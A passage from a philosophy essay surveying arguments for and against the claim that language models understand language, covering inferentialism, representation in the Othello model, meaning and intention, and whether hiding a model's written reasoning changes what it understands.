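1. Anyone who can tell what follows from a sentence, what supports it and what it rules out understands it.
2. Language models can do this for a great many sentences.
3. So they understand a great many sentences.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take a similar approach to what models' words mean. They apply the theory of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who follows Sellars in explaining meaning by inference and by the norms that speakers share. Brandom does not start from thoughts or intentions, so Arai and Tsugawa can use his theory without deciding whether a model has any. They reject the rival theory that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, partly because it would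 make models' sentences meaningless. That is a poor reason, because the two sides disagree about whether these sentences are meaningless.

The most obvious objection is that models lack perception and action. A text-only model makes just one of Sellars's three kinds of move, the move between sentences. It cannot see a flash and say "Lightning", and it cannot fetch the dog. Millière and Buckner note that Block's own theory of meaning, which relies on the roles of concepts, also required links to the senses and to behaviour. But many newer models take in pictures, and Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes one that controlled a robot arm and could pick out a bag of crisps on a counter when asked. The objection therefore counts against some systems more than others, and it matters more for understanding a word like "salty" than a term like "prime number".

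Models also seem to lack responsibility for what they say. When an engineer tells a council that a bridge is safe, she commits herself to giving reasons, and the council can hold her to account if the bridge collapses. A model can give reasons and withdraw a claim, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Someone who follows Brandom closely may conclude that it never really asserts anything. This does not show that it fails to understand what people tell it, since a four-year-old is held responsible for very little and still understands when she is told that her shoes are under the bed.

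Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that using a word correctly does not fix its meaning. The rules for "and" let a speaker combine two statements into one and infer either one from the combination. An electrical gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high has the same structure, and nobody thinks the gate means "and". The rules give the word its meaning only if the things it joins are already statements.

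They are right about a single rule, but a model that uses "and" properly also uses thousands of other words properly, and no electrical gate does anything like that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. They think a model could learn the same weights from this community's text as from ours. But people for whom "rain" meant sunshine would not write "Take an umbrella, it's going to rain" unless they had changed the meanings of many other words to match.

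### When the inner organisation has to be right

Block's lookup machine uses words as well as anyone, so people who deny that it understands need to know whether language models resemble it. Millière and Buckner argue that models are not literally lookup tables, because although models memorise some passages word for word, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A sceptic can still hold that models only fill in the gaps between memorised examples, and can cite models that solved advanced mathematical problems but made mistakes on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

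Goldstein and Levinstein look inside the models instead. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. Under these conditions, an inner state that represents something must carry information about that thing, mirror its structure, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, and result from a selective process such as evolution or training.

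Their main example is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Another program could use the model's activations alone to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the activations for a square, the model chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board.

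So the model kept and used a record of the board, though the record may not have been a single consistent picture. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that the model relied on many local rules, some of which conflicted. Such a set of rules is less than a good player has, but much more than a list of games.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz look for signs of understanding in a model's mechanisms. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that suggests what such a sign might be. A network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first it memorised the sums it was trained on, so it answered all of those correctly but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 rounds of training it had found a general method, and it then removed what it had memorised. Tests that used only the training sums would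 not have detected the change.

On this view, understanding requires the right kind of unspoken processing, but that processing need not be verbal or secret. The Othello model, for example, kept track of the board without describing it in words, either in its output or internally.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which on most theories involve stable dispositions to act. Some philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so best explains its behaviour, while others also look for inner states with the right role. Models are hard to classify on either view, because a slight change of wording can make a model behave quite differently. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent with its own goals, or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Programs that write software over many steps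 and revise their plans when tests fail strengthen the case for beliefs and desires, but their goals come from the user. This question matters less for understanding, because a juror can follow a lawyer's argument before deciding what to believe or do about it.

### When there has to be a mental state behind the words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and certain beliefs about what the words mean.
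2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she sees something there and takes it for the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to say that Sita said something false, although her words are true as everyone else would read them. So her intention must have helped determine what she said. She need not have put that intention into words, even silently, as long as her concept of the animal led her to speak.

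The second premise is harder to defend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has the same list of numbers for "bat" whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat. They also argue that it learns only which tokens tend to go together, and that the same sort of network could process the brain activity of a fish without registering the difference. But the numbers for "bat" are the same only when they enter the first layer. Attention then mixes in information from other words, so the numbers can differ between texts about cricket and texts about caves. If a state that carries information about the animal leads a model to write "bat", the model starts to look much like Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the later numbers are also open to many interpretations, but the same is true of the firing of Sita's nerve cells.

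Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why models' sentences seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand. If the trail happens to spell out a sentence, a passer-by will read it as one, though the ant meant nothing. Strictly, this conclusion is about what models produce. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if a man pronounced French sentences without knowing French, we might doubt that the sentences meant anything without doubting that he had a mind. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that models have no concepts to go with their words, models cannot understand what people tell them either.

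Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, appeal to rationality instead:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on how much rationality thinking requires. Plenty of people ignore the evidence that they are bad drivers, and they can still think. If being rational allows for lapses like this, a few bad answers do not show that ChatGPT is not rational. Otherwise, the second premise implies that people do not think.

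In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that Stoljar and Zhang overlook a kind of thinking that is neither rational nor irrational. For example, when a man hears "salt" and thinks of pepper, it would be odd to ask whether his evidence supported the thought. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

Some experiments that Millière and Buckner describe cast doubt on the idea that language models reason only aloud. Researchers trained a network on short programs in which one variable gets its value from another, such as a = 7, b = a, c = b. The network learned to trace c back to 7 by a method that worked whatever the letters and numbers were, so associations between particular items could not explain it. That network learned from specially written programs. In ordinary language models, researchers have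 found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what a model has learned about the world can override it. Similarly, people accept a bad argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion.

### Whether failures and training explain understanding away

Many sceptics argue less from a theory of understanding than from facts about models that seem to make talk of understanding unnecessary. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to two such arguments.

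One argument that language models don't understand starts from their failures. A model that solves a problem but fails on a slight variation may have memorised the answer without understanding the problem. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make mistakes about things they understand. For example, many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the question should have said Noah.

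The other argument is that engineers trained the model to predict the next token, so there seems to be no need to suppose that it understands anything. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that prediction and understanding may both explain the model's output, just as a woman's nerve cells and her beliefs may both explain why she took an umbrella. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" is predicting a token, but it may also be doing a sum. Saying that the model understands arithmetic also helps us forecast which new problems it will solve, while saying that it predicts tokens does not, because that description fits any output.

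These replies remove some reasons for denying that models understand, but give little reason to think that they do. Grzankowski and colleagues' positive case begins with people's tendency to treat chatbots as having minds, which they regard as evidence, though evidence that research could overturn. People also treated Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist this way. Grzankowski and colleagues restrict their case to undemanding mental states, such as belief in the sense of an inner representation with the right effects, and they admit that this may not be the correct account of belief. They are more cautious about experience, accepting that training on countless human descriptions of pain is plausibly enough to explain how a model could write a convincing one, even if it feels nothing.

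### The same words, hidden

Suppose someone asks a model how many chairs there are in 27 rows of 14. It writes "27 × 10 = 270, 27 × 4 = 108, 270 + 108 = 378" and then answers "378". In one version the user sees all of this, and in the other the company's program displays only the answer. The weights, instructions and random draws are the same in both, so the network processes the same text and has the same activations at every step. Nobody tells the model whether the user can see its reasoning, since that would change the text.

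On most of the views, the model understands in both versions or in neither. Hiding the text does not change the model's inner organisation, its training, its response to evidence or its ability to answer further questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to have beliefs about how other people, or her own future self, will interpret her words. A woman who writes herself a note and locks it in a drawer can have such beliefs, so hiding the text does not rule them out. They think the model lacks such beliefs either way. And if there is something it is like for the model to understand, it would be very strange if this depended on whether a stranger could read the text on a screen.

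Anyone who thinks that understanding requires private speech would have to say that the model understood the question while the company hid its reasoning and stopped understanding it when the user clicked "Show reasoning". People who accept only public reasoning as real would have to say the reverse, which is no more believable.

Jahrens and Martinetz's measure of thought can also change, because it depends on what the observer can read. If the model had written down a random choice, hiding that line from the observer would raise the measure above 0, even though the model had done the same thing.

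A follower of Brandom has to change part of the verdict. A user who sees "27 × 4 = 108" can challenge it, and the model, if it can commit itself to anything, has committed itself to that step in front of her. If she sees only "378", the model has made only that claim to her. Hiding the step changes what the model has asserted, but not whether it understood the question about chairs. It could still affect what the model understands later, because a user who saw a mistake, such as 118 instead of 108, could correct it, and Green thinks that speakers need the chance of such corrections.

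*The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by Buckner, allows a sharper test by proposing that a language model might do for a larger system what silent speech does for a person. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is intelligent by itself, since in its basic form it has no lasting memories, steady goals or point of view of its own. In one robot he describes, a language model writes a plan, other parts of the system add descriptions of the scene and report whether each action worked, and the model reads all of this before it writes the next step. When someone told the system to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour, it wrote steps such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason, it wrote that it should find a lighter one.

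Suppose the robot's plan also appears on a monitor. If an engineer switches the monitor off, the robot still puts the same blocks in the same bowls. If she instead leaves the monitor on and cuts the link between the plan and the rest of the robot, people can still read the plan, but the blocks stay where they are. The robot can carry out the plan only if its other parts have access to it, and it makes no difference whether people do. Similarly, when a child tells himself to use the red pencil, the words can guide his drawing whether or not his mother hears them.

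Privacy matters more when other agents are listening. Buckner describes a simulated town where researchers gave each of 25 ChatGPT agents a private "inner voice" and a public "outer voice". The agents organised a Valentine's Day celebration by talking to one another. If one of them had planned a surprise party in its private text, moving the plan to its public text would have ruined the surprise without changing how well the agent understood the plan.

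Buckner does not claim that a stream of words is enough, and he leaves open whether the other parts of such a system could understand the words well enough to use them. He also describes an experiment in which models that could not solve certain artificial problems solved at least 94% of them after learning to write rows of meaningless dots before answering. The dots seem to have helped in the same way as the numbers that Greenblatt put after his questions. Even if a company showed its users every dot, they would see none of the steps that led to the answer.
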